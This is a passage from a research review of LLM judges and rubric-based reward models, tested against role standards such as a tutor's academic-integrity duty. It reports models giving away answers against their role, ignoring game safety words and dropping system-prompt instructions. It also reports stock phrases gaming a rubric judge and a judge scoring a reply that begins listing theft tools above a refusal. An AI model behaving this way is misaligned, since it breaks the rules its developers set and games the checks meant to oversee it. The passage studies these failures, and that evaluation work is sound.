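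In the last step, accuracy made up 85% of the reward and correct format made up the rest. The judge lost more reward for swapping two answers when the gap in their quality was larger. If three answers deserve 5, 2 and 1, for example, swapping the first two loses more than swapping the last two. The judge also earned partial credit for scores near the reference, so it could learn from evaluations that were only roughly right.

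RABench measures how often a judge puts two answers in the same order as the reference ranking. RewardAnything was not trained on any of the benchmark's 50 principles.

| Judge | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything trained on pairs instead of ranked lists | 73.2% |
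| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

Training the small model to improve its own evaluations raised its accuracy by more than ten points, almost to the level of GPT-4.1. When it was trained to imitate the reference evaluations instead, it did worse than before training. Yu and colleagues suggest that it memorised the examples rather than learning to apply a principle.

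The version without principles had no access to the standard, yet it ordered about two in three pairs correctly, compared with one in two for guessing. FsfairX, an off-the-shelf scalar reward model, reached 71.4%, about the same as Qwen3-8B. Stronger models probably both follow a principle better and write better answers in general, so a judge can often find the right order by looking for general quality. On this benchmark, reading the standard raised accuracy by about 14 points, from 67.4% to 81.9%.

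How the developer words a principle also affects how well the judge applies it. Yu and colleagues tried several wordings on hard cases in which a short correct answer competes with a long incorrect one. With an instruction to consider only correctness, RewardAnything chose correctly 82.5% of the time. An instruction that good answers should be "accurate and detailed" worked less well than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred". Adding rules for how to apply accuracy and detail produced the best results among these wordings. A new rubric that only lists what a tutor should do may therefore be harder for a judge to follow than it looks.

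### From one principle to a trained model

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B on a single written principle, unlike any of the 200. The model was to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, and make its refusals gentle, with an alternative where possible. They collected 2,000 prompts from an existing safety dataset. They needed no preference labels and didn't retrain the judge.

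The trained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original. It still refused most harmful ones, and more of those refusals were warm and offered an alternative. It also did better than a model trained the same way with Skywork, a leading scalar reward model.

This is closer to a role's standard than most of the 200 principles, because the model has to withhold what the user wants while still being useful, as a tutor does. But the comparison with Skywork is weaker evidence than it seems, because Skywork scored the answers by its own learned standard, which nobody had designed to reward gentle refusals. A scalar reward model trained on examples of gentle refusals would have been a fairer comparison, though it would have required the preference data that the written principle made unnecessary.

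### How good is the reference?

Four language models produced the rankings that RABench treats as correct, and three of them are also tested on it. One of these is GPT-4.1, whose score of 82.5% measures its agreement with rankings it helped produce. RewardAnything learned from the same four models, so part of its score may reflect their shared tendencies rather than a correct reading of the principles.

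Once the algorithm has found the longest list with enough support, it places the remaining answers at the end. An answer that the four models ranked differently can therefore finish last, even if one of them placed it near the top.

People did check the benchmark, but not the training data. Two annotators looked at each ranking and decided whether it reflected the principle, and the researchers kept only the rankings that both accepted. The annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

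$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Putting 0.89 and 0.57 into the formula gives a chance agreement, $p_e$, of about 0.74. It was this high because the annotators accepted most rankings, about 85% each if they were equally lenient, so the 89% is less impressive than it sounds. Approving a finished ranking is also easier than producing one, and people may accept an order they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

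For a role, the larger gap is in the principles, which describe how an answer should read or what it should include, such as clear language without jargon. None of the five categories covers duties such as confidentiality or acting in a client's interest.

In an example published by Yu and colleagues, the principle calls for gentle teasing, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a plain refusal that suggested legal alternatives, because it contained no humour, and 2 to a jokey reply that began listing tools for the theft. Its ranking, however, placed the refusal above the jokey reply. The judge had followed the principle about tone quite faithfully, but the scores alone would have rewarded the worse reply, even though it had also been told not to endorse harmful content. A role's rubric has to cover both manner and duty, and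 the judge has to keep manner from outweighing duty.

### Yes/no principles from human feedback

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from a public dataset in which human annotators explain in a paragraph what is good and bad about an answer. A language model turned each explanation into short principles, each marked yes or no, such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the passage that supported each one. They kept a principle only if all the annotators of that answer had raised a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority view matched the extracted principle and its yes or no 88.9% of the time.

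The resulting judge reads a prompt, an answer and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the score is about 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the score is 0. Any score above 0 means that the judge thinks the answer probably satisfies the principle, whereas the scores of a Bradley-Terry model have no such fixed meaning. The judge produces a single word with no explanation, so it takes less than a tenth of a second, while judges that write out their reasoning take more than ten seconds.

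To test this, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three human annotators all agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other didn't. The principles cover matters such as accuracy, clarity, repetition and replying in the right language.

| Judge or reward model | Reads the principle | Writes out its reasoning | Accuracy on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
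| Yes/no judge | Yes | No | 91.6% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data | No | No | 89.5% |
| Reasoning version of the yes/no judge | Yes | Yes | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | Yes | Yes | 73.5% |

RewardAnything's score is surprisingly low for a judge that nearly matched GPT-4.1 on RABench. Part of the reason is that its test was stricter. RewardAnything compares answers side by side, so it had to choose correctly in both orders of presentation, and random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. On another benchmark, its accuracy was 77.1% when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It also has only 8 billion parameters, while the yes/no judge has 70 billion.

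The reasoning version of the yes/no judge scores answers one at a time, so the order of the answers can't explain why it trails. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on mathematics and code, pay too much attention to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity. If so, reasoning might lead a judge to fall back on the standard it knows best. That would be a serious fault in scoring a tutor. But the two versions were also built on different base models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

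It also doesn't contradict the RewardAnything result, where removing the written reasoning lowered performance by eight points. That experiment stopped a judge from reasoning after it had learned to do so, whereas the yes/no judge had learned from the start to answer immediately.

### What reading the standard adds

The most telling figure on PrincipleBench belongs to the Bradley-Terry model. It can't read the principle, and it came within 2.1 points of the winner, a difference of about ten pairs out of 487. Accurate, clear and complete answers are what people prefer anyway, so a model that has learned general preferences is usually right without knowing which quality the test is about. Comparing the benchmarks by this measure gives a different picture from the headline scores:

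| Test | Without the standard | With the standard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed preferences, one-sentence criterion | 51.1% | 98.5% | 47.4 points |
| RABench | 67.4% | 81.9% | 14.5 points |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | 2.1 points |

Pitis and colleagues tested one model with and without the context, while the other two rows compare separately trained models, so the comparisons aren't identical. Even so, the gain is largest where the standard can overturn the usual preference. The tutor's rubric does this when it ranks a hint above a full solution, so a high PrincipleBench score gives a tutoring company little reason for confidence.

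PrincipleBench also doesn't test the yes/no judge on unfamiliar standards, because it covers clarity, accuracy and relevance, the most common themes in the judge's training data. More than half of the principles in that data were a single word. A standard for tutors such as "leaves the final step to the student" is longer and more specific than almost all of them.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues offers better evidence that the yes/no judge uses the text. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the judge scored 76.3% when the researchers chose a principle to suit each type of question and 70.9% when they gave it "accuracy of information" every time. The judge was the same, so the choice of principle accounts for the difference.

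### When the judge writes its own standard

In much of the later work, the judge instead writes its own principles for each prompt and then applies them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether this helps by comparing judges that had no principles, principles they had written themselves, or filtered principles. The filter kept a principle only if using it had led GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to the known right answer.

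| Judge and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction following | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped the judges in one case out of four and led to slightly more mistakes in the others. Filtered principles helped in all four. The judges could evidently use a good principle but often failed to write one. But filtering requires the right answers, so a developer can't use it on new cases, and some principles may have passed only because they happened to favour the right answer.

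Liu and colleagues therefore trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better principles. It wrote principles and a critique for each set of answers, and received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the top score and −1 if it didn't. Over several benchmarks it averaged 69.9%, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. Running it 32 times and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0%. Each run may apply different principles, which helps when nobody knows the right standard. But a tutoring company that has already chosen a standard would want every run to apply the same text.

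In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, improving each in turn while the other stayed fixed. The pair averaged 74.8% over ten tests, compared with 58.9% for the same base model without training. On writing tasks from outside the training data, the pair scored 63.2%, compared with 60.3% for an earlier rubric-based system.

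But the rubric writer was rewarded when the judge picked the answer that annotators had preferred, so it learned to write criteria that reproduce those preferences. If the annotators preferred full solutions to homework problems, its rubrics would come to require them, putting in writing the same standard that a scalar reward model would have learned.

### Checking the verdicts as well as the winner

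All these judges learned mainly from whether they ranked the answers correctly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that this training can make verdicts on individual criteria worse. A judge can pick a winner by length or style and then write verdicts to match.

The judge STEP-GRM also writes its own rubric. It compares two answers on each criterion, records a win for one of them or a tie, and then names an overall winner. Its training adds two signals to the usual reward for picking the right winner. For the rubric, the model rereads its own evaluation alongside a good reference rubric, and training strengthens the choices that the reference supports. For the verdicts, a second model, the *probe*, is shown one criterion at a time, but not the overall winner, and gives its own verdict. The judge's added reward is the share of criteria on which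 its verdict matches the probe's.

Suppose a judge correctly prefers the tutor's hint to the worked solution, but rates the hint better on all four criteria. The probe also records a win for the hint on leaving the final step to the student and on asking a guiding question. But it records a win for the worked solution on naming the student's error, which only that reply does, and a tie on mathematical correctness, since both replies are correct. The judge earns full reward for picking the winner but only 0.5 for its four verdicts.

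Chen and colleagues compared the judges' evaluations with written feedback from people:

| Training | Correct winner | Match with people's criteria | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

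Rewarding only the choice of winner improved that choice but made the steps leading to it worse. Adding both signals improved all three measures, although about a third of the verdicts were still wrong. One Qwen model converted the human feedback into reference evaluations and did the scoring, and another wrote the examples that STEP-GRM learned from, so some of the improvement could reflect a shared way of describing answers.

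These results limit what the earlier benchmarks can show. RABench and PrincipleBench count correct orderings, and a judge can order two answers correctly while misreading the criteria. Nobody has shown that RewardAnything does this, and it has the advantage of being given its principle from outside. But its accuracy reward was also based on scores and rankings, with no separate check on its reasoning.

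STEP-GRM doesn't accept a rubric from the user, so we can't tell from its results how well it would apply the tutor's rubric. The probe is closer to what a tutoring company needs, because it reads criteria it didn't write. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on criteria from a fixed set of examples, but during STEP-GRM's training it had to judge new criteria that STEP-GRM had just produced. STEP-GRM averaged 79.7% on two standard benchmarks when trained with this probe, and 78.9% when trained with a model eight times larger that lacked the probe's training. Practice at judging one criterion at a time seems to have mattered more than size, at least for criteria that describe good answers from a general assistant.

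## How accurately do judges apply standards written for particular roles?

The most direct test of role duties is RoleFUZZER, the October 2026 study behind the tutor, adviser and interviewer specifications described earlier. Its judge agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But agreement was weaker on minor violations than on clear breaches, and the annotators were graduate students, not teachers, financial advisers or recruiters.

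### From a professional code to three levels of severity

Each specification by Ghate and colleagues describes the role and its situation and sets out four principles, each with three levels of severity. The judge is GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. After each reply, it reads the conversation so far and scores every principle 0 for full adherence, 1 for a partial violation or 2 for a clear breach, with a short reason. It scores all four principles in one call and is instructed not to give the benefit of the doubt.

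Ghate and colleagues wrote the levels by hand. The table summarises one principle from each of three roles.

| Principle | Full adherence | Partial violation | Clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: academic integrity | Questions, hints, or worked examples of different problems | So many hints that the solution is obvious | The final answer or a complete solution |
| Adviser: fiduciary duty | Questions about goals, risk tolerance and time horizon before any recommendation | A recommendation that ignores something important, such as the client's debts | A specific personal recommendation made without knowing the client's situation |
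| Interviewer: structured assessment | The planned questions, with requests for specific evidence | A sentence or two that candidates could use in their answers | The scoring criteria, or an answer written for the candidate |

The middle level covers violations that differ widely in severity. A tutor who explains one small step too fully scores 1, and so does a tutor who gives the answer "in all but name". Small differences in behavior can also change the score. If a student is upset, a tutor who offers one or two sentences of sympathy before returning to the lesson adheres fully to the principle of a bounded teaching role, but a tutor who offers "a few sentences" partially violates it. An interviewer who says "nice" after an answer also commits a partial violation.

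### How often the judge agreed with people

To check the judge, Ghate and colleagues gave annotators 80 conversations, about 610 turns in total. At least two annotators rated each conversation, using the same criteria as the judge but without seeing its scores. On the three-level scale, the judge agreed with an annotator 76.1% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 77.0% of the time. The figures were 90.7% and 91.0% for whether a reply was a clear breach.

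These averages don't show the large difference between roles. The study also included a villain in a fantasy game and a web agent that handles customer records under company policies.

| Role | Judge and people agree on whether there was any violation | Judge and people agree on whether there was a clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Job interviewer | 60.5% | 89.8% |
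| Tutor | 83.0% | 86.8% |
| Game villain | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Web agent | 78.7% | 95.3% |

For the interviewer role, agreement on whether there was any violation is not far above 50%, the rate at which two coin tosses would match. The criteria may partly explain this, since a rater has to notice every "nice" and "good example" and count it against the interviewer. Ghate and colleagues report agreement between people only for all five roles combined, so it isn't clear whether people also disagreed more about interviewers.

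The high agreement figures for clear breaches also need some caution, because most replies adhered fully to most principles. If one rating in ten were a clear breach, a judge that never reported any would still agree with people 90% of the time. Ghate and colleagues reported plain percentages instead of Cohen's kappa because the high share of full adherence would dominate kappa's correction for chance.

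The judge's verdicts on the web agent can be checked more reliably, because the agent's actions leave a record. Software examined which customer records the agent had changed and determined, independently of the judge, whether the agent had clearly breached a principle. The judge's verdicts matched the software's with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.89 on three principles: getting the user's consent, following company policy over user preferences, and protecting confidential data. On the fourth, doing exactly what the user asked, kappa was only 0.14. Most of the breaches the judge found on that principle were steps the agent had skipped, which the saved records couldn't confirm. A tutor's replies leave no such record, so human raters are the only available check for most roles.

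In 13 cases, the judge reported a clear breach where the annotators agreed there was none. In 10 of these, the model had breached the same principle earlier in the conversation, and the judge attributed that breach to a later reply. In one tutoring conversation, it kept citing an algebra solution that the tutor had completed several turns before.

This hardly affects RoleFUZZER's results, which count the worst reply in each conversation, but it would matter more in training. If a tutor gave away one answer and then offered a good hint for the next problem, a judge that penalised the hint would train the model against giving good hints.

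Ghate and colleagues also point out that in 59 ratings where annotators disagreed, the judge matched at least one of them 53 times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if two annotators pick different levels out of three, a judge choosing at random would match one of them two-thirds of the time.

### What the judge found

RoleFUZZER adapts *fuzzing*, a way of finding software bugs by running a program on many generated inputs. Its inputs are simulated users with ordinary reasons to want something the role forbids, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour. Each of three models played each role in 240 conversations of up to eight turns. The table shows, for some of the principles, how many conversations contained a clear breach.

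| Role and principle | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: academic integrity | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
| Tutor: confidentiality | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adviser: fiduciary duty | 37.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Adviser: confidentiality | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Interviewer: structured assessment | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Interviewer: fairness | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

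In one conversation, a student asked for help with calculus minutes before a quiz deadline. The tutor began with "Let's walk through two specific examples from your quiz" and then worked through the steps itself. The judge recognised that the reply sounded like tutoring but left the student nothing to do, and called it a clear breach.

Violation rates are highest for principles that require the model to withhold help. Protecting confidentiality also requires refusing requests, but clear breaches of it were rare. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a principle is vulnerable when it conflicts with a habit the model learned in training. Refusing to disclose another client's finances fits the caution models learn in training, but refusing to solve an equation conflicts with their training to be helpful.

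The results for the game villain role support this explanation. When players used a safety word or said they were uncomfortable, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B often stayed in character and carried on, with clear breaches in about 60% of conversations. Under the same specification, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in only 4% of conversations but failed in the opposite way, by breaking character, in 73%.

These rates show where each model is weak under pressure, not how often it would fail with real users. RoleFUZZER searches for failures, and by the last round 60% of its new conversations were variations on scenarios that had produced the most serious violations so far.

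The figures for minor violations are also less reliable than those for clear breaches. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly breached the interviewer's principle of staying in the assessor's role in 5.5% of conversations, but 73% contained at least a partial violation. The 73% figure depends on the judgment that the judge and people agreed on least. Mistakes also add up over a conversation, because the whole conversation counts as containing a violation if the judge marks a single reply as one. If a judge wrongly marked 5% of good replies as partial violations, and its errors were independent, about a third of faultless eight-turn conversations would appear to contain one.

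### What agreement at the human level establishes

The check supports the claim that, given these criteria, replacing one of the annotators with GPT-5-mini would have changed the ratings about as much as replacing that annotator with another person. This is useful to a company that would otherwise pay people to apply the criteria.

The judge and the annotators worked from the same text, so their agreement can't show whether that text describes good tutoring. An experienced teacher might think a fully worked solution is sometimes best for a lost student, but a judge that follows the criteria perfectly would still mark it as a clear breach. The annotators, three PhD students and a master's student, could also share a misreading of what a fiduciary duty requires. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications are mostly US-centred and that real deployments may need different ones.

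Agreement between judges is weaker evidence still. Ghate and colleagues had two other models rescore every conversation. GPT-5, a larger model from the same family, agreed with GPT-5-mini 86% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B agreed 79% of the time. GPT-5-mini agreed with GPT-5 more often than with people, although those two comparisons cover different sets of conversations. Some of the extra agreement may come from shared tendencies rather than better judgment.

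### Scoring the role and the request separately

A tutor that refused to answer any question would satisfy academic integrity but teach nothing. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the judge score each reply twice. In one call, the judge scores how well the reply follows the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation begins, and ignores the user's request. In the other, it scores how useful the reply is to the user and ignores the system prompt. The separate calls are meant to avoid the interference between criteria described earlier.

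They then train a model to be as useful as possible while keeping its average compliance above a threshold:

$$\max_\theta \; J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) \ge \tau$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the trained model.
- $J_{\text{user}}$ is its average usefulness score, less a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
- $J_{\text{sys}}$ is its average compliance score.
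- $\tau$ is the threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training increases the weight on compliance when compliance is below the threshold and shrinks that weight towards zero when compliance is above it, so that usefulness becomes the main objective.

Half of the 2,000 prompts contain a conflict between the developer and the user. In one, the system prompt forbids direct answers and requires the model to reply with questions, while the user asks for a fact, which is essentially the tutor's situation. The table shows results on such prompts for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last column is a simple average of the two scores.

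| Training | Compliance | Usefulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Rewards compliance only | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rewards usefulness only | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The model trained only for usefulness largely stopped following the system prompt. This is clear from the separate scores but not from the average, which is close to HIPO's.

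This design has two weaknesses for a role such as tutoring. The threshold applies to the average, so a model could reach 0.7 by complying perfectly in seven of ten replies and not at all in the other three. The usefulness judge isn't told that it is scoring a tutor, so it applies the standard of a general assistant and will tend to mark down a hint. Chen and colleagues checked their scores against those of other leading models, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

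### Criteria for the role and criteria for everyone

Some requirements, such as not inventing references, apply to a tutor and a cardiologist alike. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate such requirements from those that a role might change. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as "as a data scientist", and made a second version of each without the role. They scored eight models on both versions.

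Criteria that hold in every role cover unsupported facts and explicit instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences. Software checks the explicit instructions, and a judge checks the rest. Role-sensitive criteria cover qualities such as depth of expertise and whether a plan or document is complete enough to use. The judge checks both versions for these qualities with the same checklist, which doesn't mention the role, so a model can't gain points just by sounding like a data scientist. A separate style checklist does mention the role, and the judge uses it only when the user assigned a role.

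Scoring the criteria separately showed a trade-off. When given a role, four Qwen models gained 18 to 20 percentage points in expert depth and GPT-5.4 gained 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. All eight models followed explicit instructions less often, by 17 to 30 points. In a single overall score, the gain in expertise could have hidden that loss.

To check the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, three people scored 100 pairs of responses. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.60 and 0.70, and kappa between the people was 0.62. As in RoleFUZZER, the judge agreed with people overall about as well as they agreed with each other, but this did not hold for every criterion. Agreement was high for expert depth and low for tone and consistency of style.

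High agreement with people didn't always make a judge's comparisons reliable. The judge agreed well with people on whether claims about a subject were correct. But when Ji and colleagues had models from other companies rescore 200 pairs, the judges disagreed about whether assigning a role made responses more or less correct. A few errors that consistently favour one kind of response can reverse a small average difference while hardly affecting agreement. All the judges scored expert depth higher on average when a role was assigned, so that result is safer to rely on.

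The roles in this study are only short phrases that impose no duties. The judge has to recognise expertise, which a general assistant should also show, but never has to mark down a response for giving the user too much.

### Judging a fictional character

Judges and people disagreed most in that study about tone and consistency of style, which matter a great deal when a model plays a fictional character. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models choose between two replies in role-play conversations. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing had compared the replies on seven abilities, including moving the story forward, staying true to the character and keeping the user engaged.

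| Model | Average | Following instructions | Role consistency | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B, the best general open reward model | 70.6% | 76.0% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 71.0% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 82.0% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 94.0% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

The weakest general reward models did slightly worse than random guessing. GPT-5 did well at checking whether a character followed instructions, which is a fairly concrete question, but was much worse at judging whether a reply was engaging or in character.

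Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM, a scalar reward model that does not read a rubric. It beat the best general model by about 18 percentage points. For its training data, annotators ranked five replies to each prompt by overall impression, guided by the same abilities the benchmark covers. Ding and colleagues argue that having people define and score each quality separately adds noise when the qualities are subjective. They also found that discarding uncertain rankings made training more stable.

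The result is good evidence for learning a standard from examples when people can recognise quality more easily than they can describe it. But it isn't a fair comparison of learned and written standards, because RoleRM learned from annotators who applied the benchmark's own criteria, while the general models had no comparable training. The gap shows that examples from the right domain help, but not how well a judge would do with equally careful written criteria.

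Giving a judge a rubric doesn't ensure that it applies a role's standards accurately. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a rubric-reading judge to train character models and found that stock phrases suited to almost any character could still score well (*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*).

### Choosing a judge before any expert has graded

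Human ratings are expensive, especially from professionals, so a developer may need to choose a judge before having any. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, faced this problem with an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They propose six stages:

1. Decide which qualities a judge can score, and write the criteria.
2. Look for missing scores, invalid scores, and judges that give every answer the same score.
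3. Compare small judges that run on the institution's own computers with large commercial ones.
4. Check whether judges favour models from their own family.
5. See whether the choice of coach depends on the choice of judge.
6. Compare the judges with human experts.

They carried out the first five stages in October 2026 with five judges and two versions of the coach. The coaches responded to 200 scenarios that Claude had written, and no dental expert had checked the scenarios or graded the responses. These are the judges' scores for one of the coaches:

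| Judge | Correctness | Safety | Responses flagged for invented claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 11.5% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 15.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.73 | 0.82 | 21.5% |

The judges all read the same criteria, but their correctness scores for this coach varied by 0.22. No judge scored the two coaches more than 0.04 apart. If a dental school required an average safety score of 0.9, this coach would pass under four judges and fail under the fifth. The strictness of any fixed threshold, including HIPO's 0.7, therefore depends on the judge.

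Some of the judges' errors can be spotted without dental expertise. A fault in one coach made it continue some responses with repeated, unrelated or invented text until it reached the length limit. Four judges scored these responses much lower for relevance than the other responses, but Granite-4.2-30B scored them almost the same, at 0.98 compared with 0.99.

Other disagreements can't be settled this way. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses for invented claims when no other judge did. It may have been too strict, or it may have caught errors that the other four missed. DeShong and colleagues leave the question open and plan to include those responses in the expert review.

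Agreement with large judges is also a weak test of small ones when the large judges disagree with each other. The two commercial judges' rankings of responses for safety had a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Two of the small judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other on six of the seven metrics, but for safety that is a low standard.

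In the sixth stage, experts would grade responses without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. RoleFUZZER's judge passed the same test, except that the raters here would be professionals. The test would still leave much of the coach's role unmeasured, because the seven metrics include clinical correctness, completeness and safety, but none covers whether the feedback helps a student learn to reason.

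## When do judges ignore or misread the rubric they are given?

A judge can fail to apply a rubric in two ways. It may ignore the text and give much the same verdict whatever the rubric contained, or it may misread the text, for example by overlooking an exception. A single verdict rarely shows which has happened. Suppose a response gives a full worked solution and then invites the student to check the answer. If a judge passes it on "leaves the final step to the student", the judge may have ignored the criterion, or it may have counted the invitation as leaving a step.

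Researchers test whether a judge follows its rubric by changing one thing and running the judge again. If they reverse the meaning of a criterion, the verdict should reverse. The verdict should stay the same after an *equivalent rewrite*, which changes the rubric's wording or numbering but not its meaning.

### Finding the line that applies

A company's written standard for tutors might run to many pages, with only a line or two relevant to any one reply. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can find such a line, using profiles of users instead of roles. Each full profile contained about 200 statements of a person's values, drawn from answers to the World Values Survey, and four statements about style, such as a preference for short answers or a warm tone. The judge read the profile, a question and two replies, and had to choose the reply the user would prefer.

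None of the six judges and reward models chose correctly more than about 75% of the time when given the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly in that condition. But the filter can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the full profile still contained the relevant statements. Adding the other statements made the task much harder.

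When values mattered, one judge, GPT-4.1-Mini, scored 5 to 6 points higher if it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. One profile included the statement "God is not important in my life". Without written reasoning, the judge chose a reply that affirmed faith. With it, the judge cited the statement and chose the reply that acknowledged secular alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Llama model didn't improve when they wrote out their reasoning.

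Ghate and colleagues also had models choose between a reply that matched the user's beliefs and one that matched how the user liked to be addressed. On average, the models chose the reply with the right style 33 percentage points more often. The preference remained when the profile was cut to four value statements and four style statements, so it wasn't only because style was easier to find in a long text.

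These prompts didn't say whether values or style should come first, so choosing style broke no instruction. But it shows that a judge may fall back on style when its instructions don't settle a conflict between the two. If a tutoring company's standard covers both duties and manner without ranking them, its judge could reward a warm, brief reply that gives away the answer. Stating the priority should help, since accuracy with the full profile was highest when the prompt ranked values and style correctly.

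### Reversing the reply, then the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for judges that ignore their rubrics altogether. They first trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the text of a HealthBench criterion, without the reply. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88% across replies from four models. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50% on this measure.

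Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Suppose most tutors' replies get the mathematics right and few leave the final step to the student. A classifier that had seen enough verdicts could guess "pass" for the first criterion and "fail" for the second from the criteria alone. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) takes the finding that verdicts can be predicted this way as a sign that the rubric sets the standard, as it should. In its experiments, which kept the judges and outputs fixed while changing the checks, the rubric affected results more than the judge did.

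Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria may simply be harder to meet, so they ran two more direct tests. In the first, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one reply that satisfied a criterion and another that violated it. The researchers inspected the pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each reply separately. This is how its verdicts came out over 493 pairs:

| Verdicts on the two replies | Share of pairs |
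|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" for both | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both | 22.7% |

A judge guessing at random would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs. When the two verdicts are the same, one of them is correct, so these figures imply that about 60% of individual verdicts were correct. The inexpensive models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested did better, at 70% to 80%. Some failures may also be due to the replies, since a small model wrote them and might not always have met the criterion as intended.

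The second test kept the reply but reversed the criterion. For example, a requirement to recommend something became a requirement not to recommend it. The verdict reversed, as it should have, in only 16.8% of cases with replies from Gemma and 32.2% with replies from Llama. The judge usually returned "violated" for both the criterion and its opposite, in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases.

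Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the basic test of a role rubric, in which the worked solution should fail "leaves the final step to the student" and pass "completes the final step for the student". However, a judge can correctly mark both a criterion and its opposite as "violated". If the opposite of "names the correct dose" is "names a wrong dose", a reply that names no dose violates both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, which reduces the risk of counting correct verdicts as mistakes but may not remove it.

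The larger limitation is that all these verdicts came from a single judge, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Stronger judges can do far better when changing the standard reverses the right answer, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the experiment by Pitis and colleagues. The results therefore justify testing a small judge before using it, but they are a poor estimate of how often judges in general ignore their rubrics.

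### Renumbering the levels

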